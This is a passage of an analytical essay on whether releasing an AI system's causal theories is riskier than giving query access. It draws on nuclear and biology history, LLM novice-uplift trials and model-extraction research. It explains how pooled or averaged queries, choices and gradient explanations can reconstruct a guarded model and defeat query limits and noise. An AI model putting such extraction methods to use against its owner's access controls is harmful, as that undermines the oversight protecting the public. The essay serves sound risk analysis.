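A reader can also approximate the answer. With the lake theory, they can simulate a year by drawing each variable at random, causes before effects, using the theory's probabilities. If the fish die in 3,000 of 10,000 simulated years, the chance is about 30%, with a typical error of half a percentage point. The error depends on the number of simulated years, not the number of variables, so a theory with 200 variables would take only 2 million random draws for similar accuracy.

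The reader can predict the effect of an intervention by fixing the chosen variable and simulating as before. Intractability therefore offers less protection than it might seem to, because a saboteur mainly needs to know what an action will do, which forward simulation can predict.

Reasoning backwards from observations is much harder. Bengio and colleagues give the example of wet grass. The chance that rain wets the grass may be easy to calculate, but the chance that it rained, given that the grass is wet, depends on every other way the grass could have got wet, including snow and sprinklers. Someone using simulation would have to discard every run that didn't match the observations. If there were twenty observations and each independently matched half the time, about one run in a million would be left. In general, even approximating the answer with a guaranteed margin of error is NP-hard.

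A saboteur who wants to know why an attempt failed is asking a backward question of this sort, and so are the wardens when they find dead fish. Rare outcomes also take a lot of computation, because something that happens in one year in a million will probably not turn up in 10,000 simulated years.

### Searching for the worst intervention

So far the reader has known which intervention to ask about, but someone who wants to do as much damage as possible has to search for it. In the lake example, there are 9,921 ways to set at most three of the twenty variables:

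1 + (20 × 2) + (190 × 4) + (1,140 × 8) = 9,921

The 1 is for the option of doing nothing, 190 is the number of pairs of variables, and 1,140 is the number of triples. Setting three variables also leaves fewer states to add up, so the same laptop could calculate the exact effects of all 9,921 options in about half a minute.

With 200 variables there are 10,587,201 candidates, and the laptop would need about six hours to simulate 10,000 years for each. If the saboteur could set as many as six variables, there would be more than five trillion candidates and the search would take about 340 years.

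No known method is fast for every search either. *Finding MAPs for belief networks is NP-hard* proves that a related task, finding the single most probable state of everything in the network, is NP-hard even when the network is very compact. But a saboteur needs only an intervention that is bad enough, not the worst one, and can read in the theory that the fish depend on oxygen and start there. A person acting alone can also rarely control six variables at once, and the interventions such a person could carry out take the least computation to search.

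Computing is therefore a weak barrier for a theory like the one about the lake, even at ten times the size, but a much stronger one when each mechanism takes a great deal of computing.

### From quantum physics to chemistry

The equations of quantum physics are short, but Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can use them directly to predict the properties of particular molecules. The description of a quantum system grows in the same way as the list of lake states. Describing 300 particles with two possible states each can take 2^300 numbers, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Approximate simulations based on the equations work for small systems but fail as the systems get larger.

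Chemists therefore have their own theories, which apply to fewer things and give less accurate predictions but need far less computing. Biologists use their own concepts for systems too large to work out from chemistry, and these concepts predict only fairly abstract properties.

Someone who had only the equations of quantum physics would still need to do a great deal of work to make a poison. A good theory of how certain molecules act on the body would remove most of that work, although in principle it adds nothing that the equations don't already imply. A laboratory that judged the hazard of its theories by generality alone would wrongly worry most about the equations.

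A Scientist AI gives less weight to theories whose consequences take too much computing to work out, because it can't accurately estimate how well they fit the data. It therefore favors more usable theories. But how much computing is too much depends on what a large trained network can do, so a person with a laptop may still find a favored theory unusable.

### What the withheld network is worth

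Bengio and colleagues observe that theories in human science explain the data well mostly when people combine them with simulators and other inference tools. In Scientist AI the main tool is the inference machine, a network that uses amortised inference, so training it takes a lot of compute but querying it afterwards takes little. A laboratory that publishes a theory but keeps this network private withholds much of what makes the theory useful.

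A trained network saves more money the more answers the reader wants. Suppose a theory is much slower to simulate than the lake's, and each answer costs £1,000 to calculate from scratch. Training a network costs £10 million, and each answer from the trained network costs a penny. Someone who wants a single answer can pay £1,000 and has little need for the network. Someone who wants to check all 10.6 million interventions on up to three of 200 variables would pay £10.6 billion from scratch, but only about £106,000 with a network that somebody else had already trained.

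The reader could also train their own network, for a total of about £10.1 million. They would not need the laboratory's data because, as Bengio and colleagues explain, the network can in principle learn entirely from examples simulated from the theory. Their example is the game of Go, whose nine rules fit on one page of code. Nobody can calculate perfect play from these rules, but a computer can use them to generate as many practice games as it has time for. By training on such games, AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, became better than any human player.

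Withholding the network would therefore stop people who can't raise £10 million but would hardly slow a government. The real price is unknown. Bengio and colleagues say that researchers have so far tried their methods for finding theories only on short theories of particular domains, and that nobody has used the related inference methods at the scale of today's leading models.

### The same knowledge in different forms

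The amount of computation needed to answer a question also depends on how the laboratory writes the theory down. *A Knowledge Compilation Map* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2002) compares ways of writing down the same logical knowledge by how compact they are and which questions a computer can answer from them quickly. Knowledge compilation converts knowledge once, perhaps with a lot of computation, into a form that makes later questions quick to answer. Amortised inference is similar, but the network's answers are approximate.

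For example, suppose ten rules each say that at least one of two valves must be shut, with a different pair of valves in every rule. The rules take ten lines to write. A list of the cases that satisfy all ten, each naming one shut valve from every pair, would take 2^10 = 1,024 lines, and for a hundred such rules it would take about 10^30. The list does let a reader see immediately that the rules don't contradict one another. Finding this out from the rules themselves may take impossibly long when they are like those of the switch puzzle.

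In its compact form, the lake theory fills two pages, and the reader has to calculate each answer. A table of every intervention's effect on the fish would let the reader look up each answer instead, but at fifty lines a page it would run to about 70 million pages.

Two documents can therefore contain the same knowledge but require vastly different amounts of computing to derive answers from it. A laboratory might use this by publishing a theory in a form that makes useful questions easy to answer and dangerous ones hard. However, any reader with enough computing could convert the theory into a form that makes the dangerous questions easy too, and would only have to do so once.

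Once one person derives a harmful consequence from a theory and posts it online, everyone else only has to read it. Suppose 1,000 readers are able to derive such a consequence, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of doing so and posting it. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. A laboratory that estimates only what an average malicious reader could derive will miss this risk.

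### Three physicists with a library

In 1964 Livermore, a US nuclear weapons design laboratory in California, began the Nth Country Experiment to measure how far a few capable people could get with public knowledge. The National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified US documents, has collected the records the government has released about the experiment.

Livermore asked two young physicists, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to produce a credible design for a nuclear weapon from unclassified sources alone. A third, Robert Selden, joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They could use the laboratory's computers but could communicate with their supervising committee only in writing, so that its members' facial expressions would not give anything away. Livermore expected the work to take a year. It took about three years and three person-years of effort. Dobson recalled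 that James Frank, a veteran designer who edited the report, told them the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb.

Three person-years of derivation is little work for a consequence of that size, and any government could have supplied it. But the physicists were in the top quarter of those with American doctorates, and Frank suggested, when asked, that not just any three physicists could have done it. Unlike the wartime designers, they also knew that a bomb was possible and had twenty years of published work on explosives, shock waves and reactors, which is much more than a general theory. And they never had to build anything or obtain the nuclear material, which the National Security Archive still considers the main barrier.

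It isn't certain how good the design was. Nobody built it, and the Nuclear Museum notes that some experts doubt it fully succeeded. The original report included a critique by two Livermore reviewers, but the government has blacked out so much of the critique that their objections are unclear.

### What people can't write down

Frank recalled a common belief after the war that another country could get the secret of the atomic bomb "on a few pieces of paper". He thought most technical people would disagree, because understanding is much harder to transfer than facts.

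The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi developed this into an argument in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). Explicit knowledge can be put into words or symbols, and therefore copied and sent. They define tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly" (quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*). The usual example is knowing how to ride a bicycle. They argue that weapons design depends on so much tacit knowledge that if a generation of designers retired without successors, their weapons would in an important sense be uninvented, even if every textbook survived.

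Wartime Los Alamos is a good test, because most of the physics was known before the laboratory opened. MacKenzie, in *Knowing Machines*, reports that the physicist Eugene Wigner expected designing the bomb to be easy once the nuclear material was available. The first plan called for eighteen physicists and twenty assistants. Less than three years later the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff, mostly because practical matters that had looked simple turned out to be hard.

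A detailed design did not save other countries this work. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a full description of an American bomb. Mackenzie and Spinardi point out in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that the Soviet designers included some of Europe's best physicists and had Stalin's full backing, yet took four years to copy the bomb, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Part of the delay came from producing plutonium in a country ruined by war, so the four years don't reflect a lack of tacit knowledge alone. The British also took longer than the Americans, although several British scientists had worked on the American project.

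In the decades after the war, computers took over much of the calculation but not the judgement. Designers at Los Alamos and Livermore told MacKenzie and Spinardi that their programs, some of them a million lines long, still relied on approximations that they had to adjust after each test explosion. One said that they "can't even write down all the relevant equations, much less solve them". These designers had some interest in stressing the value of their own experience. But by their account, even with sound theory and the world's fastest computers, they couldn't fully predict what a particular device would do.

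MacKenzie and Spinardi caution that their findings don't rule out people willing to take short cuts building a crude device fairly quickly. The need for tacit knowledge seems to make a reliable weapon harder to build more than it does a crude one, and a crude one may be all that a malicious person wants.

### Novices with and without a model

Two trials published in 2026 tested under more controlled conditions what novices can do with written knowledge and how much interactive answers add. Both compared novices who had only the internet with novices who could also question large language models.

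*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week trial in a fully equipped laboratory. The 153 participants, who had little or no laboratory experience, were randomly assigned to work either with access to LLMs or with only the internet. Their tasks modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that is not known to cause disease. Four of the 77 people with LLMs completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

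With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times. People with models also got further on average, and they had a higher completion rate than people without models on 21 of the 22 monitored steps.

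*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on problems they could solve at a computer, and the result was very different. Accuracy was about 5% for novices without models and just over 17% for those with them. The paper's headline figure, that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate, is a ratio of odds. On three of the four problem sets with expert scores, novices with models beat experts who had only the internet.

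Together the trials suggest that by mid-2025 models had made it much easier to find out what to do, but had done little to help beginners do it at a laboratory bench. People in both of Hong's groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single model. That makes sense if they lacked tacit knowledge, which is easier to pick up by watching someone than by reading.

Neither trial compared a written theory with a model's answers. Everyone could use the internet, and one group also had a model's answers, so the trials measure what answers add to text. They are not evidence that answers are more dangerous than theories. To test that, researchers would have to give one group only a causal theory and another group only a model.

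Hong's internet group, however, gives some idea of how far text alone takes a beginner. Its 76 members had textbooks, databases, published research and free materials, but 71 did not complete the core tasks in eight weeks. A malicious beginner would also have to set up a laboratory and obtain the materials, which is much harder in some fields than in others.

In one set of tasks, Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the published paper that described the method they needed. Models gave no measurable advantage on these tasks: the internet group scored 0.582 and the group with models scored 0.534. Zhang and colleagues suggest that providing the paper replaced a literature search with a reading task. If so, a good written source can replace much of what a model offers, which would support treating texts as hazardous. The evidence is thin, because the researchers accidentally left out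 part of the instructions for these tasks. A paper that describes a method is also closer to a recipe than to a causal theory, so it leaves the reader much less to derive.

### A cost that falls after publication

All these estimates describe what people could do at a particular time. A theory remains available after it is published, and the tools for using it keep improving. In 1944 a group of women at Los Alamos spent weeks working through one mathematical model on hand-operated calculators. By the mid-1960s the physicists in the Nth Country Experiment could use a laboratory's computers, and anyone can now buy a far more powerful computer.

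Language models may reduce the need for skill in the same way. In Zhang's study, models working alone often did better than novices using them. On one set of molecular biology questions, the best model scored 0.492 alone, while novices with models averaged 0.253. Someone who gives a published theory to such a model and asks what follows from it may not need to understand the theory. If so, the reader's skill matters less than how capable a model the reader can get. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a good guide to the worst that current systems could do.

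The laboratory's decision to keep its network private gives less and less protection as this happens. Companies also release models whose weights anyone can download, and these tend to trail the best private models. If the lag were a year, then a year from now anyone with enough computing power could run a derivation that only the laboratory's own model can manage today. The comparison is rough, since a general model might still have to work through slowly what a network trained on that theory does at once. But the company that released a model can't block questions put to a downloaded copy, so the reader would have both the theory and a way to draw inferences from it offline.

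As an invented example, suppose a derivation costs £1 million when the theory comes out, the cost halves every year, and the people likely to misuse it can spend £10,000. They could afford it in less than seven years, once the cost had fallen a hundredfold. Only the cost of computing and of skills that a model can supply would fall this way. Better models will reduce the total much less where the main cost is bench work or scarce material. In mathematics, a result needs little besides computing and thought, so nearly all of the cost could fall.

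Better models also help other people find the same theory without the laboratory, which limits the harm the release adds. Say a laboratory publishes in 2027, malicious amateurs can first carry out the derivation in 2030, and another group would have found and published the theory in 2033. The release then adds risk from those amateurs for three years. If the other group would have published in 2029, it adds none. A laboratory that considered only what amateurs could do with the theory in 2027 would estimate no added risk from them in either case.

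## What answers give away, and what control the owner keeps

A published theory gets easier to misuse as computers and models improve, and by then the laboratory can do nothing about it. A laboratory that instead lets people query its model can still change the rules, because every question goes through its computers. But the model also does much of the user's work, and someone who collects enough answers can reconstruct the theory behind them.

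### What the owner can still do

*Structured access* (Shevlane, 2022) introduced the name for this kind of arrangement, in which developers let people interact with an AI system at arm's length instead of handing it over. The aim is to keep safe capabilities available while preventing dangerous ones from spreading. Shevlane says the developer must restrict how people use the system and stop them from getting around the restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering it. Once a theory is in print, nobody can restrict how people use it or stop them from modifying it.

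The owner of a model of the lake could check who is asking, limit each person to ten questions a day, refuse some questions and log the rest. If the model had the effect of the air pump wrong, the owner could also correct it for everyone who asked afterwards, whereas a mistake in a published theory remains in every copy.

Suppose the laboratory learns after the release that one question leads to a way of permanently ruining the lake. If twelve people a year would find this method, a published theory would give it to 120 people over ten years. Under query access, if the laboratory notices the problem after six months and starts refusing the question, it will have given the method to six people, and it can identify them from its log. It can also refuse the question without drawing attention to it. If it had published the theory, it could only issue a warning, which might point malicious readers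 to the entry they need.

Refusing a question has no effect on answers the owner has already given. The six people keep theirs and can pass them on, so each answer is as irrevocable as a published theory. The owner does gain the chance to act before more answers get out.

How these powers are used also depends on who holds them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes how structured access lets a developer enforce its policies, monitor use and revoke access, with the developer making all these decisions itself. Developers have a reason to refuse paying customers very little and to refuse competitors more than safety requires. The paper proposes putting regulators in charge of access instead, with different tiers for people who are learning, exploring or doing frontier work, but it doesn't show how well regulators would do this.

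### An answer fits the asker's case

A model does the inference for the asker's own situation. The warden of another lake could tell the model that the lake is shallow, has no pump and lost its fish in August, and ask for the most likely cause. To get the same answer from the two pages of theory, the warden would have to check which entries hold for that lake, replace the ones that don't, and reason backwards from the dead fish to the cause.

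For someone with a single aim and little skill, an answer may therefore be more useful than the theory. Suppose 1,000 people would act on some harmful consequence if they knew it, but only 10 could derive it from the theory. Publishing the theory gives the consequence to those 10. If all 1,000 instead ask a model whose guardrail wrongly lets through 2% of their questions, 20 get it. Query access is then the more dangerous release, but it would be the safer one if the guardrail missed fewer than 1% of the questions or if more than 20 people could do the derivation. Either way, anyone who has the result might post it for the rest.

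One advantage of tailored answers for the owner is that people have to describe their case to get one. A question about when the fish in one particular lake would be easiest to kill suggests what the asker has in mind, and the owner can refuse to answer it and keep a record. Someone who asks in general terms reveals less, but gets a general answer and has to adapt it without help. The question is far from conclusive evidence of intent, because a warden worried about sabotage might ask the same thing as a saboteur, but the owner gets no evidence at all about someone who reads a published theory at home.

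### How answers add up to the theory

Suppose the laboratory keeps the lake theory secret, but users know from textbooks which variables directly cause which and lack only the probabilities. A user can ask how likely an algal bloom is if somebody sets fertiliser, heat and the shortage of grazing animals to yes, then ask again with heat set to no, and continue through all eight combinations. Those eight answers are the theory's entry for blooms. Repeating this for all twenty variables reproduces the entire theory with at most 160 exact answers. The user can then work out the effects of all 3.5 billion interventions offline, where the owner can't monitor or refuse queries.

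Answers that each look harmless can be harmful together. At most eight of those 160 questions are about how likely the fish are to die.

A user who doesn't know the causes has to find them as well. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, worked out how few experiments this takes. In each experiment, the experimenter randomises some variables, for example by coin toss, and leaves the others alone. If a coin toss decides whether fertiliser goes into the lake, and blooms still correlate with fertiliser, the fertiliser must affect the blooms, because blooms can't affect a coin toss.

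To be sure how two variables are related, the experimenter has to test the pair twice. One way is to randomise just one of them in one experiment and neither in another. An experiment that randomises both shows nothing about a direct link between them. The quickest plan works by halving. The first experiment randomises ten of the twenty variables, the second randomises five from each group of ten, and so on, until every pair has been on opposite sides at least once. For N variables this takes

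⌊log₂ N⌋ + 1

experiments, where the brackets mean rounding down, and in the worst case no plan can do it in fewer. Twenty variables need five experiments and 1,000 variables need only ten. If the experimenter can randomise at most two variables at a time, twenty variables need 14 experiments, and if only one at a time, 19.

However, each of the five experiments provides much more information than a single answer, because Eberhardt and colleagues assume that it reveals every dependence and independence among all the variables. To learn as much from answers that each give one probability, a user might need the probability of each of the lake's roughly one million states. An owner who let users download thousands of complete simulated years would come much closer to giving them what the theorem requires.

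The theorem also assumes no hidden common causes, no feedback loops and no bias in which cases the experimenter sees. A real lake would probably have a feedback loop, since dead algae release nutrients that feed the next bloom.

A user who gets only single answers can still find the lake's causes by a crude method. To find what affects the fish, the user sets each of the other 19 variables to yes or no, with at most three at yes, and asks how likely the fish are to die. There are 1 + 19 + 171 + 969 = 1,160 such questions. Because the fish have at most three direct causes, the answers identify those causes and give the probability of death for every combination of them. Repeating this for all twenty variables takes 23,200 exact answers. These cover only about one in 150,000 possible interventions, but they determine the results of all the rest. A user who chose each question based on earlier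 answers would need fewer.

At ten questions a day, the 160 answers would take 16 days and the 23,200 would take more than six years. A limit on questions therefore protects the theory much better when outsiders don't already know what causes what. But a hundred people who pooled their answers could collect all 23,200 in just over three weeks, so the limit works only if the owner can tell when people are working together.

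Both counts also depend on the user knowing which twenty variables to ask about. The most valuable part of a new theory may be the discovery that a certain variable matters. A user who has never heard of the animals that graze on algae won't think to ask about them, but the published theory lists them.

### Recovering a theory from choices

An owner who answers questions about only one outcome, such as whether the fish die, can still reveal other parts of the theory. Suppose, as before, that fertiliser harms the fish only by causing blooms. A user asks how likely the fish are to die with blooms set to yes and then to no, and the answers differ by 40 percentage points. Doing the same with fertiliser gives a difference of 20 points. In the simplest case, fertiliser must therefore raise the chance of a bloom by 20/40, or 50 percentage points, although the owner has never answered a question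 about how likely blooms are.

In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a far more general result of this kind, in which the user sees only an agent's choices and gets no probabilities.

Suppose the angling club can pay £30,000 to insure itself against losing £100,000 of fish. Insurance is worth buying if the fish have more than a 30% chance of dying. An adviser that replies only "insure" or "don't insure" seems to reveal little, but a user can ask about invented years. In one such year, there is a chance q that a burst dam kills all the fish, and otherwise the pump runs all summer. When q is small the adviser recommends against insurance, and as q rises the advice switches. If it switches at q = 12.5%, then

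0.125 + 0.875 × p = 0.30

where p is the chance that the fish die with the pump running. So p is 20%. By halving the range each time, a user could find p to within a tenth of a percentage point in about ten questions.

Richens and Everitt use such switching points to recover the entire theory. They prove that, in almost all decision problems of this type, an agent's choices are enough to work out which variables cause which, and with what probabilities. This covers every variable that affects the outcome the agent cares about, including those the agent never observes.

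The proof needs strong assumptions. The agent must make the best choice under every mixture of interventions on every variable, and someone must tell it which intervention has occurred. The user must know what the agent is trying to achieve. The agent's decision must not affect the thing it is deciding about, as buying insurance doesn't affect the lake. "Almost all" also allows exceptions. If a variable made the club's losses more erratic without changing their average, it would never alter the advice of an agent that considers only the average, so nobody could detect the variable from that advice.

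If the agent's choices are slightly worse than the best possible, the user gets an approximate theory. When the agent's shortfall is small, the theory's errors grow in proportion to it. The theory may also omit weak causal links. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that can cope with fewer kinds of change to reveal part of the theory.

### Agents that act over many steps

The insurance adviser makes a single decision, which does not change the lake. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents whose actions do change their surroundings. It shows how to recover the probability that a given action in a given situation leads to a given result.

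For example, suppose a robot looks after the lake's pump, and a user wants to know how often the pump starts when the robot presses the button. The user gives the robot a goal in which its first move must commit it to one of two outcomes: the pump starts at most k times in 100 presses, or it starts more than k times. A competent robot picks whichever is more likely. The user repeats this with different values of k, and if the robot changes its choice at about k = 70, the pump starts about 70% of the time.

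The estimate P̂ can differ from the true chance P by at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Here n is the number of sub-goals in the longest series the agent can handle, and δ is the largest fraction by which its success rate falls short of the best possible. The pump goal has about 201 sub-goals, since each press involves reaching the button and then seeing the result. The estimate is within 4.6 percentage points of the true 70% for a perfect agent, and within 6.5 for one that succeeds half as often as the best possible agent. To make the error ten times smaller, the user would need an agent that can handle about a hundred times as many sub-goals.

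Richens and colleagues note that their method works when the agent's weights are private, as they are for anyone who can only query the agent. They tested it on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 situations and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the method still recovered the environment with a low average error.

They present this mainly as good news for safety, because people could extract an accurate model of the world from a capable agent and use it to check the agent's plans. But an outsider with unlimited access could run the same procedure, so an owner can't easily sell the use of a very capable agent while keeping everything it has learned secret.

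The result has limits, so some information might stay hidden. An agent that pursues only immediate goals reveals nothing about these chances, because the same choices can be best whatever the chances are. The chances of rare events are also hard to recover. With the same 201 sub-goals, the error bound for an event with a 0.1% chance is about 0.3 percentage points, three times the chance itself, so a hazard that depends on a rare event could go unnoticed. The method also can't always identify which of two simultaneous changes causes the other. If a bloom and a shortage of oxygen appear in the same week, the recovered model can predict both without showing which one caused the other.

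An agent that sometimes chooses at random reveals less, but it usually still reveals something. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to such agents. For the pump, with a shortfall of 40%, the guaranteed error rises from about 6 points to about 11. The proof stops working at a shortfall of 50%, because an agent could then choose between the two options at random every time, and its choices would carry no information.

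Cifuentes also covers agents that see only part of their environment, provided their goals refer to what is actually happening in it. An agent whose goals refer only to what it observes can do perfectly well without learning how the environment works, so there may be no such knowledge to recover.

The proofs concern idealised agents and the experiments used small simulated environments, so neither shows how many questions it would take to recover a useful theory from a large commercial model. A model's probabilities would be easier to work from than an agent's choices, but they might be inconsistent from one answer to the next. Bengio and colleagues' Predictor is meant to be consistent and accurate on causal questions, so the closer it came to its design, the easier it would be to reconstruct its theories from its answers.

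### What an explanation adds

Users and reviewers have good reasons to want explanations along with answers, but explanations can reveal the theory much faster than answers alone. In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) measured this difference in speed for gradients, a common kind of explanation. A gradient lists how much the output would change if each input rose slightly, and developers use it to show which inputs mattered most.

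The simplest case is a linear model. Suppose a model scores the health of a lake by multiplying each of 19 measurements by a fixed weight, then adding the results and a constant. Someone who gets only scores needs 20 of them to work out the 19 weights and the constant. The gradient of this model is the list of weights, so one gradient and one score are enough. In general, recovering a linear model with d inputs takes d + 1 scores, or one gradient and one score.

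Milli and colleagues prove something similar for a network with one layer of hidden units, each of which contributes nothing until a weighted sum of the inputs rises above zero. The graph of its output consists of flat pieces that meet at creases, one for each hidden unit. The gradient is constant on each piece, and its change at a crease gives that unit's weights but not their signs. The user finds each crease by repeatedly halving a segment of a random line, then uses a few ordinary outputs to determine the signs.

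With 1,000 inputs and 100 hidden units, the network has 100,100 weights. Ignoring constant factors, recovering them takes roughly 100,000 outputs but only about 460 gradients. The proof requires exact gradients and hidden units that are different enough from one another, and it doesn't cover deeper networks. But in experiments on two standard image datasets, a simpler method that works on networks of any shape also cut the number of queries by orders of magnitude. Milli and colleagues conclude that a company offering standard explanations of this kind would effectively give away its model.

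An explanation in words can save a user even more questions than a gradient can. If the lake model gave the direct causes of a variable on request, 20 explanations would reveal what causes what, and at most 160 further answers would supply the probabilities. At most 180 replies would therefore replace 23,200. A user who had never thought of the grazing animals could also learn about them from an explanation.

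The explanations that would help people judge whether an answer is safe also reveal the theory. The owner could partly solve this problem by giving explanations to reviewers and only answers to everyone else. The design that Bengio and colleagues describe would allow this, because the system can return an answer with or without the Explainer's statements. But honest users would then have to act on answers whose grounds they can't check.

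### When answers reveal less than the theory

Answers reveal less than the theory if users can't get enough of them to reconstruct it, but a saboteur may need only part of the theory. The lake theory's entries for blooms, oxygen and fish contain at most 24 numbers in total, and someone who wants to kill the fish could ignore the other entries. An owner who limits the number of answers therefore has to consider the smallest dangerous part of the theory, which may take only a few questions to recover.

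A narrow service can be safer than a broad one, as long as the owner considers what users can infer from the permitted answers. Suppose the owner lets users ask the model what happens to fish if farms stop using fertiliser, but not what happens if they use it. The model predicts that without fertiliser, the fish die in 10% of years. Public records show that fertiliser washes in every other year and that the fish die in 20% of all years. If nothing else links fertiliser and fish, users can work out the withheld answer, which is that the fish die in 30% of years with fertiliser, since the average of 10% and 30% is 20%.

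The owner could also make the answers less exact, by adding random error or by rounding. A random error of about 5 points would hide many weak causes. But it would hinder a warden choosing between two treatments that differ by 3 points much more than a saboteur, who is usually looking for a strong effect. A 40-point effect would still show up as roughly 33 to 47 points. Users could also average a hundred independent answers to the same question, which would reduce the typical error from 5 points to half a point. To prevent this, the owner would have to return the same inexact figure each time. Rounding has a similar weakness, because questions about mixtures like those in the insurance example can reveal where a rounded answer switches from one figure to the next.

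Oversight can do more than any of these measures, but only if somebody examines the answers together, across a user's whole history and across users who may be cooperating. Even then it is hard to tell who is dangerous, because a biologist and someone who wants to misuse the theory would ask much the same 160 questions to find out how the lake works. The owner would have to rely on knowing who the users are, which is practical for a few dozen research groups and much harder for a public service with millions of accounts.

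Whether theories are the greater hazard therefore depends heavily on how the laboratory would provide answers from an opaque model instead. If it would give brief answers on a narrow subject to a small number of people it has checked, publishing the theory reveals far more. If it would answer and explain almost anything for anyone, users could eventually rebuild much of the theory, and query access would mainly delay its release. A three-year delay, for example, would still give the laboratory time to find hazards and prepare for them, unless another group published the same theory first.

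## What reviewers can see in a theory and in an answer

Extra time before a release is useful only if somebody can find the hazards in what is being released. A theory gives reviewers more to read than an opaque answer does, but also far more to look for. People who consider theories safer to release also underestimate how easily an answer can be checked. They expect reviewers to read what a theory asserts, work out which harms follow, and hold back the theory or its hazardous part. They expect that nobody can do the same for an opaque answer.

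### How much of a theory a person can read

The lake theory is short enough to read in an afternoon. A theory with 5,000 variables, printed in the same way, could contain 40,000 numbers and fill 500 pages. Each entry would still be as easy to read as one in the lake theory, because it would name at most three direct causes. But harm usually follows from several entries together. If every variable has three direct causes, as many as 3^10 = 59,049 routes can lead to a single variable from causes ten steps back. A reviewer can't trace them all by eye, so they have to use calculations and rely on the results more than on the text.

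Some entries in a theory may be unreadable on their own. In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues write that some mechanisms in a Scientist AI's theories could be complex numerical formulas, and that in principle a theory could even include the settings of a specialised machine learning predictor. They call this a last resort because such a theory would not be compact. Reviewers would find those settings as hard to interpret as an opaque model.

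A theory may also introduce quantities that nobody has used before. Reviewers know what happens to fish without oxygen. If the theory contains a new measure of a lake's condition, reviewers can see what raises it and what it affects, but they have no experience of what happens when somebody pushes it to an extreme. They could ask the model, but its most precise answers may be uninterpretable even when its theories are clear. The review would then depend on opaque answers, which it was supposed to make unnecessary.

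A reviewer can also understand a statement without seeing that it is dangerous. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) argue in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that no clear line separates hazardous biological information from the rest, and that even an account of how a common drug works could help someone malicious. They write that US rules on research with both good and harmful uses apply only to seven kinds of experiment on certain listed organisms, and that it is easy to imagine hazardous work the rules would not cover. A reviewer who compares a new theory with a list of known hazards may miss others, because the theory is valuable partly for implying things nobody has thought of.

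### Catching all of the hazards

Suppose a theory has 20 serious hazards and a reviewer has a 95% chance of catching each one. The chance of missing at least one is

1 − 0.95^20 = 64%

A reviewer who has a 99% chance of catching each of 20 hazards, independently of the others, still has an 18% chance of missing at least one. To get that below 5%, the reviewer would need about a 99.7% chance of catching each hazard.

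A second reviewer helps a great deal if the two make unrelated mistakes. If each catches 95% of hazards, both miss a given hazard only once in 400 times, and the chance of missing any of the 20 falls to about 5%. But reviewers with the same training tend to overlook the same things. If half of each reviewer's misses are hazards that nobody with that training would recognise, two reviewers have a 41% chance of missing something, and even a thousand would have about a 40% chance. The laboratory would then gain more from one reviewer with a different background than from any number of reviewers with the same training. The same problem arises if it uses one AI system both to write the theories and to review them.

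A missed hazard does no harm until somebody else finds it. Suppose malicious readers have a 10% chance of finding each of the 20 hazards. Without a review, they have an 88% chance of finding at least one. With a single reviewer who catches 95% of the hazards, their chance of finding one that the reviewer missed is about 10%, so even an imperfect review is well worth doing. The true figure may be lower, since a hazard that is hard for the reviewer to spot is probably hard for others too. It may also rise over the years, as more people read the theory with better tools. If malicious readers eventually had a 50% chance of finding each hazard, the 10% would become 40%.

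These figures take the reviewer's success rate as given, but it depends on how much the reviewer has to examine. A laptop can calculate the effects of the lake's 9,921 small interventions in half a minute, but a person judging one result per minute would need about four weeks of full-time work. At that rate, judging every intervention on up to three of 200 variables would take 88 years. Reviewers would have to let software discard most of the results, which it can do only if somebody has specified which outcomes are bad.

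Readability is most useful when the reviewer starts from a known bad outcome and works backwards. The fish have at most three direct causes, each of which has at most three of its own, so going back three steps from any outcome brings in at most 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 variables, even in the theory with 5,000. A reviewer with a list of 50 feared outcomes could read all the relevant entries in a few weeks. With only an opaque model, the reviewer would first have to find those variables by asking questions. A written theory helps much less with harms the reviewer hasn't imagined.

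### Three findings in biology

Biologists have had to decide several times whether to publish something that looked dangerous. Lewis and colleagues describe three cases.

In 2001 Australian researchers trying to control mouse populations published a paper on an altered mousepox virus that had killed mice vaccinated against the ordinary virus. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so readers worried that a similar change might make smallpox resistant to its vaccine. The Australian government thought publication was safer, largely because another group might otherwise make such a change to a contagious virus without realising the danger. Others thought the paper should not have been published. Some experts later credited the paper with prompting work on smallpox drugs, because it had shown that a vaccine alone might not be enough.

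A second group at the same institution argued that the result was predictable and that nobody should have attempted the work. If they were right, a reviewer with a good theory of these viruses could have found the hazard without an experiment. However, it is easier to call a result predictable once it is known.

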